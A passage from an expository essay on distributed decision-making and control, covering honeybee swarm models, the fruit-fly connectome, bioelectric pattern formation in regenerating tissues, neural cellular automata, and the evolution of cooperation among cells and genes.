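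The equations simplify what bees do by assuming that twice as many rivals stop dancers at twice the rate, but the recordings suggest that a dancer stops when the signals pass some threshold. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (March-Pons and Pastor-Satorras, 2024) replaces this proportional response with a non-linear one. It also cites a finding that cross-inhibition makes decisions more stable but less accurate, so a mechanism that reliably produces agreement may not produce the best choice.

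### When it is better to stay undecided

In the model, the inhibition needed to break a tie falls as the sites improve, from 3.56 when v = 2 to 1.69 when v = 3 and 0.87 when v = 5. A swarm with β = 2 would therefore stay tied between two sites of quality 2 but quickly choose between two of quality 3. Pais and colleagues point out that staying tied is sensible when both sites are poor, because the uncommitted scouts can keep searching. In one of their simulations, a swarm stayed tied between two poor sites until its scouts discovered a better one, which it then chose.

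Each scout responds only to the sites she knows and the bees she meets. The colony as a whole waits if both sites are poor and chooses one if both are good, but no scout has to follow that rule herself.

While a swarm waits, it uses up the honey the bees carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that a swarm could gradually increase its stop signalling until it settles for a poor site. This idea comes from the model, not from observing bees.

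Real swarms often have more than two sites to choose from. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, found that with the rates Pais and colleagues used, the model can't break a tie among three or more equal sites. They therefore separated what scouts do alone (discovery and abandonment) from how they influence each other (recruitment and stop signals). The outcome depends on the ratio of interaction to solo activity. For three sites of quality 5, a ratio of 1 leaves the swarm tied and a ratio of 10 always produces a choice. At a ratio of 3, the swarm chooses only if one site gets a large enough lead.

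The ratio needed to rule out a tie grows roughly with the square of the number of sites. For that reason alone, a swarm with many equally good options could get stuck, even though its scouts all want the same result. Reina and colleagues assume throughout that scouts share the same interests. Worker bees can have conflicting interests over reproduction, but every scout in a homeless swarm needs a nest.

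### A similar contest among neurons

Seeley and colleagues looked for cross-inhibition in bees because neuroscientists already used it to explain decisions in brains. In the Usher–McClelland model, one population of neurons accumulates evidence for each option, and each population inhibits the other in proportion to its own activity. The animal chooses when one population's activity passes a threshold. Without noise, the simplest form of the model is

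dy_A/dt = I_A − k y_A − w y_B

where y_A and y_B are the activities of the two populations, I_A is the incoming evidence for A, k is the rate at which activity leaks away and w is the strength of inhibition. If the evidence is equal, a lead grows at the rate w − k. Inhibition stronger than the leak therefore breaks a tie, as strong stop signalling does in the swarm.

The two systems share a type of feedback, but it enlarges a lead in different ways. Inhibition between the neurons does so directly, whereas stop signals do so by supplying uncommitted bees. A scout can also switch groups, while a neuron in this model stays in its population and changes only how active it is.

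Sulis (2023), in *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics*, takes the comparison further by proposing insect colonies as stand-ins for nervous systems, because researchers can watch every level of a colony at once. This could work well for some purposes. The equations above show why a tie breaks in both cases, and experimenters can test such an explanation more easily on bees than on neurons. But a similarity in one mechanism doesn't establish that colonies and brains represent the world, learn or remember in similar ways.

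A group that settles on one option may also choose better than its members would. Sulis describes experiments by Edwards and Pratt with *Temnothorax* ants, which like dark nests with narrow entrances. Single ants chose equally often between a dark nest with a medium entrance and a bright nest with a narrow one. When the researchers added a decoy, a dark nest with a wide entrance, the ants began to favour the dark nest with the medium entrance, even though the decoy gave them no new information about either original nest. Decoys did not change the preferences of whole colonies given the same options.

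One possible reason is that an ant in a colony may inspect only some of the nests, and so never makes the comparison that misleads a lone ant. But working as a group doesn't always help. In another study Sulis describes, colonies of the ant *Myrmica rubra* found food less effectively when their nest had two entrances instead of one.

A majority vote can be right more often than any single voter. If three people each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, a majority of them is right 89.6 per cent of the time. *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, a short book on how nervous systems work, uses this example to argue that a brain could combine the judgements of many regions without a chief executive. The calculation assumes that the three people make their mistakes independently. If two of them copied the third, the majority would be right only 80 per cent of the time. Scouts recruited by the same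 dance, or neurons with the same input, may fall between these two cases.

### Who is in charge of a nervous system?

*Philosophy of Neuroscience* argues that the nervous system is a "heterarchy", in which many controllers act partly independently and can affect each other in any direction. This differs from the common picture of a pyramid, in which information rises to an executive at the top, which sends commands back down. For example, a small region of the hypothalamus controls the body clock, and the human neocortex can change the clock's rhythm only indirectly, by getting the person into the light.

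A system without an executive needs another way to keep its controllers from working against each other. In a leech, each ganglion, or local cluster of neurons, selects a movement, but the ganglia influence each other until they settle on the same one. An animal's controllers also get feedback from the same world, and hormones and neuromodulators reach many of them at once. In vertebrates, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, combine evaluations from many regions and send signals back to them. The book compares this to voting. A distributed system may therefore still have a place where many of its conflicts are resolved.

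Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2016), in *Control without controllers*, make a similar proposal for executive control, the regulation of thought and behaviour. Using insect groups as their model, they suggest that this control may come from simple rules by which many parts interact, rather than from the special modules that most researchers look for.

Octopus arms are an example of local control. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. An arm disconnected from the brain can still extend almost normally when an experimenter stimulates it, so the arm contains much of what it needs for that movement. This doesn't show that the arm decides when to reach or what to reach for. As with the robots of Zhu and colleagues, one part of the system may set the direction while another controls the details of the movement.

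### The wiring of a fly

To learn how a whole nervous system makes such decisions, researchers need a map of its connections. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2025) maps the neurons and synapses of one adult female fruit fly. Earlier maps covered either the brain or the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of the spinal cord, but this one joins the two. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and the cord about 20,000. Roughly 1,300 descending neurons run from the brain to the cord, and 1,850 ascending neurons run from the cord to the brain. The details below come from the version *Nature* accepted in May 2026.

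The researchers estimated how much each neuron could influence every other. They simulated a steady signal in one neuron and calculated how it would spread, weighting each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. This produced about 24 billion scores. A high score means roughly that few steps separate two neurons. It doesn't show whether one would excite or inhibit the other, and Bates and colleagues warn that the scores can't replace experiments.

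Bates and colleagues looked at the fly neurons that drive muscles, release hormones or act on internal organs, and found that most groups received their strongest influence from sensors in the same part of the body. For example, sensors in the pharynx have the strongest influence on the neurons that move it. Those movements change what the sensors detect, creating a feedback loop.

Weaker connections link these loops over longer distances. When a fly eats, food also reaches its crop, a storage organ with sensors that can influence the pharynx. These sensors could slow feeding if the crop is filling too fast, which the pharynx's own sensors couldn't detect.

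Ascending and descending neurons carry many of the long-range links. They fall into clusters, which Bates and colleagues matched with activities such as walking, feeding, steering in flight and responding to threats. One neuron often reaches several parts of the body. For example, a descending neuron called DNg27 connects both to neurons that power the wings and to brain cells that release an energy-mobilising hormone. It could therefore make the fly beat its wings harder and provide the energy to do so.

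The clusters also influence each other. A threat-response neuron, DNp38, can stiffen the legs by activating opposing muscles. It also excites another neuron, which inhibits a neuron that starts walking. A threat could thus make the fly brace and stop it from walking away. This resembles cross-inhibition, except that the two activities don't compete as equals. Bates and colleagues compare the arrangement to "subsumption architecture" in robotics, in which each module can run its own behaviour and some modules can use or override others.

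When the researchers divided the fly's nervous system into 13 networks, ten had more than the median influence on at least one group of output neurons. The three exceptions were the network related to the central complex, which handles navigation, and the left and right olfactory networks. The olfactory networks include most of the mushroom body, which the fly uses to learn associations, such as which smells predict harm.

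Bates and colleagues propose that these regions supervise particular actions instead of running all of them. For example, one mushroom-body neuron, which could learn to respond to smells that have no bad associations, inhibits a descending neuron that makes the fly walk backwards from unpleasant stimuli. A safe smell could therefore stop an unnecessary retreat. Most of the retreat circuit would still work without this input.

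The fly has 1,316 descending neurons, more than its 1,031 output neurons. A small number could be enough if descending neurons only carried the brain's commands, as in the classical picture. Many of them have slightly different versions of the same pattern of connections, and both descending and ascending neurons have many output synapses in the brain as well as in the nerve cord. In The Transmitter's article *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, the neuroscientist Anita Devineni says that organs are basically controlling themselves, with "gentle nudges from longer-range signals".

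That description may underestimate the nudges. The influence score falls with the number of steps between two neurons, so a region that controlled behaviour through several intermediaries would also get a low score. The wiring alone therefore can't distinguish weak influence from indirect control. Experiments that disrupt the central complex or mushroom body provide better evidence. Bates and colleagues cite these as having limited and specific effects on behaviour, whereas disrupting a region that controlled everything the fly does should affect far more.

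The map also comes from a single fly, and the researchers have identified the cells on both sides of only 18 per cent of the synapses. *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reports that the map doesn't yet include neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons use to communicate, but that the team plans to add them. It is still unclear how far the arrangement extends to other animals.

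### A signal can be everywhere without control being everywhere

Recording from many brain regions while an animal chooses between left and right seems a more direct way to locate a decision, because experimenters can test which regions' activity predicts the choice. Bates and colleagues cite studies in mice that found activity that predicted the choice across the brain, and consider these results consistent with distributed control.

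However, activity that predicts a choice may reflect the choice without helping to cause it. Suppose one neuron determines whether an animal turns left or right and sends a copy of its signal to 99 others. An experimenter could predict the turn from any of the 100 neurons, although 99 of them had no part in causing it.

The fly's wiring contains a likely example. Two descending neurons that influence the wing-steering muscles also connect to an ascending neuron, which leads back to the central complex. This pathway could signal an upcoming turn to the fly's internal compass. An experimenter recording from the compass neurons might then find activity that predicts the turn before the fly's body moves, although the signal on this pathway comes from neurons that are already steering.

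Swarms have the same problem. After the scouts reach a quorum, thousands of bees warm up their flight muscles. Their temperature would predict the departure very well, but most of them never visited a nest site or took part in the choice.

Timing can rule out some candidates, because activity that appears only after the animal has made its choice can't have caused it. But earlier activity may not have caused the choice either, since both may have a common cause. If hunger makes a mouse favour the left, where it last found food, its hunger will be detectable in many brain regions before the choice, including some that don't affect the choice.

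Changing the activity is a stronger test. Silencing a region shows whether the animal needs it, but the animal may need it for seeing the options or staying awake rather than for choosing. A more informative test is to push the region's activity towards "left" and check whether the animal goes left more often. Even then, a negative result can be misleading if another region compensates, so an experimenter may have to change both regions at once to find out that either can control the choice.

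The experimenter also has to specify which decision is being studied. A fly's leg circuit may control how far the leg bends, while a threat-response neuron determines whether the fly stands still. In split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, there is also the question of whether only one individual is making the decisions.

### Solid and liquid brains

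Researchers who compare colonies with nervous systems call a network with lasting connections a "solid brain", and a group whose members move around and change partners a "liquid brain". A fly's nervous system is a solid brain, and a swarm is a liquid one. This difference affects what each can do with the same kind of feedback.

In a solid brain, the meaning of a signal can depend on where it goes. The spikes of the fly's retreat neuron cause a retreat because of the cells they reach. This allows very specific control, such as separate pathways for extending and bending a joint. Learning can also change a single connection without changing the rest. But a pathway may depend on particular cells that others can't easily replace.

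A scout bee may never meet the same partner again, so she can't rely on a fixed connection, and her dance has to convey the location itself. Without fixed connections, any scout can recruit or stop any other, and losing a few scouts removes no particular pathway. The state of the contest is stored in the number of bees supporting each site rather than in the connections between bees. Uncommitted bees can look for new sites while the contest continues.

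Members can help pass information through a group without knowing it themselves. *Hive Minded*, a study of foraging honeybees, found that stop signals reduced dancing for food, and that the bees giving the signals probably had no direct knowledge that the food had changed. Their signals still helped the colony adjust.

Neurons with opposing tendencies stay in the same animal, but a swarm that takes off with its scouts evenly divided may have trouble staying together in the air. Stop signals help prevent this by settling the disagreement before the swarm leaves.

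The two kinds of network also distribute influence differently. In the equations for the swarm, every scout is equally likely to meet any other, so only the size of each group matters. Gray and colleagues designed a model of similar decisions for agents on a fixed network, where it also matters who pays attention to whom. Suppose the first of three agents attends only to the second, the second only to the third, and the third to both of the others. Near the point at which the group tips towards a decision, a piece of evidence has twice as much effect on the outcome if it reaches the second agent rather than either of the others.

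All three agents in this example follow the same rule, and none gives orders. The second agent has more influence only because two agents attend to it. So local rules alone don't ensure that control is shared equally.

The distinction between solid and liquid systems is not sharp. Brains rewire themselves as they learn, and neuromodulators spread through tissue to cells not directly connected to their source. Some insect colonies keep the same nest for decades, which gives their moving members a lasting structure to work in.

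## How do cells build a body that none of them plans?

Unlike a swarm of bees choosing among existing nests, the cells of a wounded salamander have to build something. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a leg cut at any point along its length. Its cells replace the missing part and stop when the leg is complete. A leg is far longer than any cell, so no single cell could measure the result.

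In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) describes other tissues that reach their usual form from an unusual start. When experimenters displaced the eyes and jaws of tadpoles, the organs moved along unnatural paths and stopped once they formed a largely normal frog face. A tail grafted onto a salamander's side slowly turned into a limb. In *Collective intelligence*, McMillen and Levin (2024) point out that the cells at the tip of the grafted tail became toes even though nothing was wrong in their immediate surroundings.

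Tissues can also reach the same form by a different method. A ring of about eight cells normally forms a newt's kidney tubule. If experimenters make the cells much larger, fewer of them form a tubule of the same diameter. If the cells are larger still, a single cell bends around itself to form the tubule.

### How cells share electrical states

Levin's explanation starts with the voltage across cell membranes. All cells, not only neurons, produce this voltage with membrane channels and pumps that control the movement of ions. Most cells also have gap junctions, channels that connect the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next and let electric current and small molecules through. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) argues that evolution used this equipment to build and repair bodies long before it used it in brains.

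An open gap junction tends to even out the voltages of the cells it connects, which by itself would erase any pattern. But many channels and gap junctions respond to voltage as well as affecting it, and this feedback can keep neighbouring regions at different voltages after the original cause has gone. Voltage also influences which genes a cell switches on. A pattern of voltages could therefore store a target shape, and cells could keep growing and moving until the body matched it.

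Gap junctions may also change what a cell works for. A molecule that arrives through one mixes with the cell's own molecules and carries no mark of where it came from. Levin applies this to stress, by which he means a system's response to the difference between its present state and its target. If one cell's stress molecules spread to its neighbours, the neighbours respond as if the stress were their own, and their response may help the first cell. In Levin's view, cells in a body are as selfish as free-living ones, but the "self" they look after is larger.

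Some experiments show that cells can choose an identity as a group. The two sides of an early embryo normally switch on different genes, which determine where the heart and other organs will lie. If experimenters interfere with the signals that come before this step, each side becomes "left" or "right" at random, but all the cells on one side still take the same identity. If each cell had chosen independently, each side would have been a mix of left and right cells.

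### The cognitive light cone

A single cell regulates conditions such as its own acidity, while a regenerating limb regulates a structure made of many cells. To compare such systems, Levin uses the "cognitive light cone", the boundary in space and time of the events that a system can measure and try to affect. The name comes from diagrams in the theory of relativity. Levin's diagram plots distance against time, and the time axis covers both the past that the system can remember and the future it can anticipate.

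A tick has a small cone because it senses and affects only what is nearby and has little memory. A dog remembers much more, but probably can't plan for next month or events in the next town. Humans can work towards goals that span the planet or extend beyond their own deaths.

On this account, joining cells enlarges the cone in space and time. Signals from distant cells can affect what each cell does, and the tissue can maintain an organ for longer than any single cell lives. One body contains many overlapping cones because its cells, its organs and the whole animal each have their own goals, which may conflict.

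Levin calls the scheme semi-quantitative and says it needs much more work. Before drawing a tissue's cone, an observer has to decide which of its activities are goals. The natural test is to disturb something and see whether the tissue restores it. By that test, the shape of a leg falls within the cone of an axolotl's tissues.

### Worms with two heads

If a tissue stores a target, it should be possible to change the target and leave the cells' genes alone. Planarians are good animals for this test because a piece of one can regrow into a whole worm, normally with one head. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, summarise the experiments, which Durant and colleagues carried out:

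1. The researchers briefly altered the electrical signalling in the worms' bodies.
2. Pieces of these worms then regenerated with two heads.
3. When the researchers cut the two-headed worms again, the pieces still grew into two-headed worms.
4. The change lasted through further rounds of cutting until a different electrical treatment reversed it.

The worms' genomes remained normal, which rules out a mutation. The treatment still affected regrowth after later cuts, so a lasting change in the tissue must affect how many heads grow.

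This doesn't show that the record itself is electrical, because the change in voltage might have flipped a chemical or genetic switch that then stayed in its new position.

### From a cell's energy to a tissue's pattern

In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) simulated how a tissue could come to maintain a pattern when its cells only need to stay alive. They used the French flag problem, in which a sheet of identical cells has to form a blue, a white and a red stripe. Wolpert devised the problem to discuss how a chemical gradient could determine what cells become.

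Each simulated cell contains some amount of a molecule called a morphogen, which determines its colour. Below 5 units the cell is red, from 5 to 10 it is white, and above 10 it is blue. All the cells start out blue and have the same neural network, which receives:

- the cell's level of morphogen;
- its energy, stress and colour, both now and one step earlier;
- how similar it is to its neighbours;
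- the size of its patch, meaning the cells of the same colour that open gap junctions connect to it;
- the percentage by which that patch differs from the size of one stripe.

The network then sets how far the gap junctions open in each direction and how much morphogen the cell passes on. It can also send out a "stress" molecule and another that reduces stress. Despite these labels, the molecules affect a cell's behaviour only if evolution produces a network that responds to them.

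A cell starts with 70 units of energy, loses 0.8 at every step and dies if it runs out. It would last at most 87 steps without gaining more. The energy it gains depends on how closely its whole stripe matches the flag, so a cell can die because of what distant cells do. An evolutionary algorithm selected the tissues with the highest percentage of correctly coloured cells over 100 steps of development. It ran for 250 generations of 350 tissues each.

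The tissue that Pio-Lopez and colleagues studied most closely had 95.1 per cent of its cells right by step 90. Four were wrong, which implies a sheet of 81 cells. Stress rose at about step 55, mainly where the red stripe would form, and fell almost to zero as the flag took shape. The researchers then disturbed the same tissue in several ways.

| Change to the tissue | What followed |
|---|---|
| Two columns of the red stripe became white at step 110 | The stripe recovered in 10 steps, and 95.1% of cells were right at step 200 |
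| The whole red stripe became white at step 110 | The tissue died at step 200 |
| Development continued for 1,000 steps | An average of 87.7% of cells were right over 20 runs |
| Stress stayed at zero throughout | An average of 67.3% of cells were right over 20 runs |

Selection had rewarded only building the flag in the first 100 steps, so the tissue's abilities to repair it and to survive ten times as long were by-products. However, the tissue died after the largest disturbance, and it seemed to do less well when its cells started with random colours.

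Stress generally mattered less than it did in this tissue, which the researchers had picked because it used stress in a lifelike way. Of ten successful tissues, only one died without stress, and three did better without it. When the target pattern changed at step 60, the tissue that depended on stress scored 89.2 per cent, while the other nine averaged 73 per cent. Stress may help cells adapt, but one tissue isn't enough evidence to show this.

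Pio-Lopez and colleagues also measured how much one cell's past helped predict another's next state. Before step 60, the red stripe predicted changes in the white stripe better than the reverse, but afterwards the white stripe was the better predictor. They suggest that regions took turns driving development. As with brain recordings, prediction alone doesn't prove that one region caused the changes in another.

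The simulation's main weakness is that it supplied information about the target from the start. Each cell received its patch's distance from the correct size, and the program compared each stripe with the flag before giving out energy. In an embryo, some process inside the body would have to make that comparison. The simulation shows that evolution can find cell policies that serve a tissue's target once the cells' survival depends on it, but it doesn't explain how their survival came to depend on it.

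### Bodies that start to change again

Long after it had finished the flag, the simulated tissue sometimes went wrong, became stressed and then corrected itself. In one long simulation run, this happened at steps 285, 322, 395 and 896. The researchers also looked for late changes in planarians.

The researchers cut fragments from the worms and treated them for three days with a drug that blocks a signalling pathway needed for regeneration. The fragments grew into headless worms, which biologists had assumed were stable. They followed 181 of these worms until they died. Between 4 and 18 weeks after the cut, 22 per cent began to change shape without further treatment. Of these, 61 per cent, or about 24 worms, regained a normal body with one head. Another 18 per cent split and grew a head at the rear. The rest grew lumps of tissue that never became heads.

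The worms resemble the simulation only loosely. The simulated tissue drifted away from a nearly correct pattern and returned to it, whereas the worms had been headless for weeks before they changed. They show that a body can start to rebuild itself after growth seems to have ended.

These results also fit poorly with a simple version of the idea that tissues work towards a target. Most of the worms never replaced their heads, although a headless planarian can't eat and slowly shrinks. Perhaps their tissues still had a target but couldn't reach it, or perhaps the drug had changed the target. Counting heads can't distinguish these possibilities.

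### What capable cells do for evolution

The model of Pio-Lopez and colleagues is a neural cellular automaton. An ordinary cellular automaton is a grid of cells whose states change step by step, according to a fixed rule that depends on the states of nearby cells. A neural cellular automaton replaces the fixed rule with a small neural network. Researchers can train or evolve the network until the cells together produce a chosen pattern. Some of these automata can grow an entire image from a single cell.

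Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024), in *Evolutionary Implications of Multi-Scale Intelligence*, used such automata to study how the abilities of cells affect evolution. Their main target was a Czech flag on a grid of 8 by 8 cells. Each simulated genome had one part for the starting state of every cell and another for the settings of the neural network.

The researchers could vary how often cells acted on their network's output. At every step, each cell's network computed a change to the cell's state, which took effect with probability P_D. When P_D was 0, the cells never acted, so evolution had to find the right starting state for all 64 of them. When P_D was 1, every change took effect. The researchers also added noise to the changes, and in some versions gave each cell several copies of the part of the network that computes them, so that the cell could average the copies' outputs.

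Evolution progressed much faster when it could change the rule the cells followed than when it had to specify the pattern directly. The evolved cells also coped well with different simulation settings and modified targets. One likely reason is that a mutation in the shared network can change how every cell behaves, while a mutation in a starting state changes only one cell. Active cells can also correct poor starting states. Selection then acts on the finished flag rather than on the quality of those states, so some flaws in the genome may persist harmlessly.

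This fits Bennett's claim that delegating control makes a system more adaptable. But Hartl and colleagues varied how reliably the cells could act and how well they could compute, not how tightly the whole constrained them. The cells also had no rewards of their own. As with the simulated swimmers, evolution scored only the whole, so no cell could gain at the flag's expense.

### Why acting at the same time matters

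Even capable cells may fail to make a change that requires all of them to act at once. *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment* (Tissot, Levin and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of how this problem could disappear. Each unit in the model can only take one of two actions to reduce its own stress. The model adds positive feedback on the timing of the units' responses, which loosely resembles how weakly connected oscillators synchronise.

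At some point the behaviour changes abruptly. Groups of units start to act together, responding to outside stress with one of two actions, as single units did before. The system also becomes measurably better at solving problems.

An invented example shows what synchronisation can do. Suppose four units are each in state 0 or state 1. A unit has 1 point of stress for every partner in a different state, plus 2 points if its state doesn't suit the surroundings. All four are in state 0 when the surroundings begin to favour state 1, so each has 2 points of stress. A unit that changes alone differs from three partners and has 3 points, so it does better to change back. If all four change at the same moment, each unit's stress falls to 0.

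Four changes that would each be harmful alone become one helpful change when they are made together. The two learners choosing between A, B and C were similarly stuck because their payoff could rise from 0 to 8 only if both moved to A together. Synchronisation can therefore give a group an option that none of its members has alone, without giving any member a new goal.

The group won't necessarily use the option well. Four units that always move together can no longer spread out across both states, which would be a disadvantage if the surroundings favoured a mixture. Tissot and colleagues discuss a possible link with cells that divide in step, during development and in the evolution of multicellular life, but the model shows only that this kind of transition can happen.

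### Knowledge in the connections

None of the four units needs any information about the group as a whole. Watson and Levin argue more generally that a collective's knowledge lies in the organisation of the connections between its parts. They take the idea from connectionism, which explains learning in neural networks as a change in the connections. They argue that any network of parts that respond to weighted signals could in principle learn in this way, including a network of genes or of cells joined by gap junctions.

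Their main example is the Hopfield network. A small one might have four units, each with a value of +1 or −1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs from the others and takes the sign of the total as its value. The network stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) if the weight between each pair of units is +1 when they have the same value in the pattern and −1 when they don't.

Now change the first unit to −1. It receives

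(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3

The total is positive, so the unit returns to +1, which completes the pattern again. With different weights, the same four units would restore a different pattern. No unit contains the pattern, just as no cell contains a plan of a leg.

Such connections can form without a teacher or a reward for the whole group. Under Hebbian learning, the connection between two units changes to make whatever they have often done together more likely to happen again. In some conditions, weakening stressed connections is enough. Watson and Levin therefore think that a group could begin to work as a unit before natural selection acts on it as one.

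In biology, too, the arrangement can matter more than the material. McMillen and Levin describe skin cells called keratocytes, which crawl towards the negative electrode in an electric field, while fragments of the same cells crawl towards the positive one. Someone who had studied only the fragments would have predicted the wrong direction for the whole cell.

But the pattern that the network above shows also depends on its recent history. The same weights preserve both the original pattern and its mirror image, (−1, −1, +1, +1), and the network settles into the mirror image if someone flips three of its four units. Watson and Levin report that planarians also have two stable outcomes, so the electrical treatment may have moved the worm's tissues from one existing state to the other without reorganising their connections. The parts matter too, because a Hopfield network works only if its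 units respond to their inputs in the right way.

### Could genes and gradients explain it?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still see no need for collective goals. On this view, cells build a body by switching genes on and off in response to chemical gradients. A simple model shows how much this can explain.

Imagine nine cells in a row. The cell on the far left always contains 9 units of a chemical. Every other cell sets its own level to one less than its left neighbour's, but never below zero. The levels settle at 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1. If cells with at least 7 units turn blue, those with 4 to 6 turn white and the rest turn red, the row forms a French flag.

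The row can repair itself. If someone empties the middle cell, its level returns to 5 at the next step. The error moves one cell to the right at each step, and after five steps the whole flag is restored. No cell senses the size of a stripe or receives a reward. Pio-Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had already solved the French flag problem in other ways, for example with reacting and diffusing chemicals and with artificial gene networks. A correct pattern, or the repair of a small error, is therefore weak evidence for a collective goal.

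If someone removes the five cells on the right, the simple row never forms a smaller flag. The other four cells stay at 9, 8, 7 and 6, so three are blue and one is white. A piece of a planarian, however, forms a complete worm. A better gradient model could do this too if the cells adjusted the gradient to the length of the piece. But the model would then contain a process that corrects for the size of the whole, which is close to what Levin means by a goal.

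Genes and chemicals are part of Levin's account too, so the disagreement is about two narrower points. One is whether voltage or chemistry stores the target. To test this, an experimenter could return the voltages of a two-headed worm to the one-headed pattern, keep its gene activity and chemical gradients unchanged, and then cut it. If the pieces each grew one head, voltage would be the more likely store. If they each grew two, the target would have to be stored elsewhere. The experiment would be difficult because voltage and gene activity influence each other.

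Another open question is whether the tissue responds to the state of the whole body at all. The two-headed worms might have a local explanation, because the treatment may have left the tissue in a state in which every wound grows a head, whatever is at the other end. An experimenter could test this by comparing similar wounds on worms whose far ends differ, with and without communication between the wound and the rest of the body. If the far end affected what the wound grew only while signals could pass, a local rule would not be enough to explain the growth.

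The tadpoles with displaced organs are evidence against any theory in which each organ moves a fixed distance in a fixed direction, but the organs could still be following chemical signals to their places. To compete with Levin's account, a theory based on chemical signals would have to predict where an organ will stop when it starts from a position that the researchers haven't yet tried.

McMillen and Levin also judge explanations by whether they make new predictions, because it is easy to find a chemical explanation after a discovery. Their own view should meet the same standard, since it can explain a failure to regenerate by saying that the tissue had a different target. The headless planarians would be a good test of the electrical account, which would pass if voltage measurements in the fourth week could predict which worms would later grow heads and measurements of gene activity could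 not.

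## What keeps parts from breaking away?

In the simulated tissue of Pio-Lopez and colleagues, a cell gained energy only if its whole stripe matched the flag, so it couldn't do well at the tissue's expense. A real cell can, by dividing when the body needs it to stay as it is. It then leaves more descendants for a while, even if they crowd out the organ around them. Similarly, a worker bee can lay her own eggs and leave her sisters to raise them. Both are cases of defection, in which a part pursues its own success at the expense of the whole.

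In evolution, success means leaving copies, so a part has interests of its own if it can reproduce and passes on characteristics that affect how many copies it leaves. It doesn't have to want anything. Ott's artificial neurons had interests because Ott gave them rewards, whereas cells and genes have them because variants that leave more copies become more common.

### When helping pays

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection can favour costly help between relatives. Hamilton's rule is

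rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's version of a gene. It is 1 for genetically identical cells and ½ for human brothers and sisters with the same parents. A skin cell has a relatedness of 1 to the cells that will become eggs or sperm. Selection can therefore favour skin cells that stop dividing, provided the egg and sperm cells gain more descendants than the skin cells lose.

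George Price's equation from the early 1970s treats the same problem as a contest at two levels. For groups of equal size, it is

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

Here z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, w is the number of offspring a member has, and W and Z are the averages of w and z in each group. On the left, w̄ is the average number of offspring and Δz̄ is the change in the overall share of cooperators. Cov(W, Z) is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. E[Cov(w, z)] is negative if cooperators have fewer offspring than defectors in their own group.

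Suppose there are two groups of ten. Each member has 2 offspring, plus 5 times the fraction of its group that cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Offspring of each defector | 6 | 3 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 40 of 52 (77%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

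Defectors' share rises within both groups, but cooperators become more common overall because group A grows so much faster. In Price's equation, the difference between the groups contributes +0.36 and the differences within them contribute −0.16. Dividing the total of 0.20 by the average of 4 offspring gives the rise of 5 percentage points in cooperators' share.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. A cooperator adds half an offspring to each of ten members, so b is 5, and c is 1. Relatedness in this example is the proportion of variation that lies between groups, which is 0.36. Cooperation spreads because 0.36 × 5 is 1.8, which is more than 1.

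The advantage doesn't last if the groups stay separate. The cooperators' overall share rises for three generations, to 62 per cent, and then starts to fall. By then almost everyone belongs to group A, where defectors still have more offspring than cooperators. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps creating differences between groups or removes the differences within them.

### Starting from one cell and setting some cells aside

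Most animals begin life as a single cell, which removes almost all differences within the group. If each group in the example descended from one founder, it would contain only cooperators or only defectors, so no defector could exploit a cooperator's help. Cooperators would have 6 offspring each and defectors 2, so starting from one group of each kind, cooperators would make up 75 per cent of the next generation.

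Mutations make cells differ again as the body grows, and a mutant cell may outgrow its neighbours. But if a new body starts from one of that cell's descendants, every cell in the new body carries the mutation. A mutation that works only by exploiting normal cells then has none to exploit.

Early in development, many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. A mutant skin cell may multiply enormously, but its descendants die with the body. The exceptions are a few transmissible cancers, whose cells can pass from one animal to another.

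A germ line removes the long-term gain from defection but not the short-term one. Selection among skin cells favours whichever cells multiply now, even if they kill the animal and themselves within a year. An early germ line keeps defecting cells from becoming better at defecting over many animal generations, but new ones can still arise in each body, so bodies need other defences against cancer.

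### Fair inheritance and the parliament of genes

Genes can defect too. Most animals have two copies of each gene, and each egg or sperm receives one. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both copies an equal chance of being passed on. A gene can then leave more copies only by helping the animal have more offspring, which also benefits nearly all the animal's other genes.

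*Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines such elements as stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this doesn't help the organism or harms it. If a rare gene reaches 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring instead of the usual 50, it will spread as long as its carriers have at least 56 per cent as many offspring as other animals.

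The Segregation Distorter system of fruit flies kills sperm that carry the other copy of its chromosome, if that copy contains a certain target sequence. This reduces the male's fertility. Every gene that isn't inherited with the distorter is therefore passed on less often and gets no benefit in return, so selection favours variants of those genes that block the distorter.

In 1971 Egbert Leigh compared an organism's genes to a parliament. One gene, called a distorter, may be passed on to more than its share of offspring, but the other genes are far more numerous and all benefit from suppressing it. Suppression won't always evolve, because a suppressor may also reduce the number of offspring. If a common distorter reduces animals' offspring by 30 per cent, a suppressor that reduces them by 5 per cent will spread, but it won't if the distorter reduces them by only 2 per cent.

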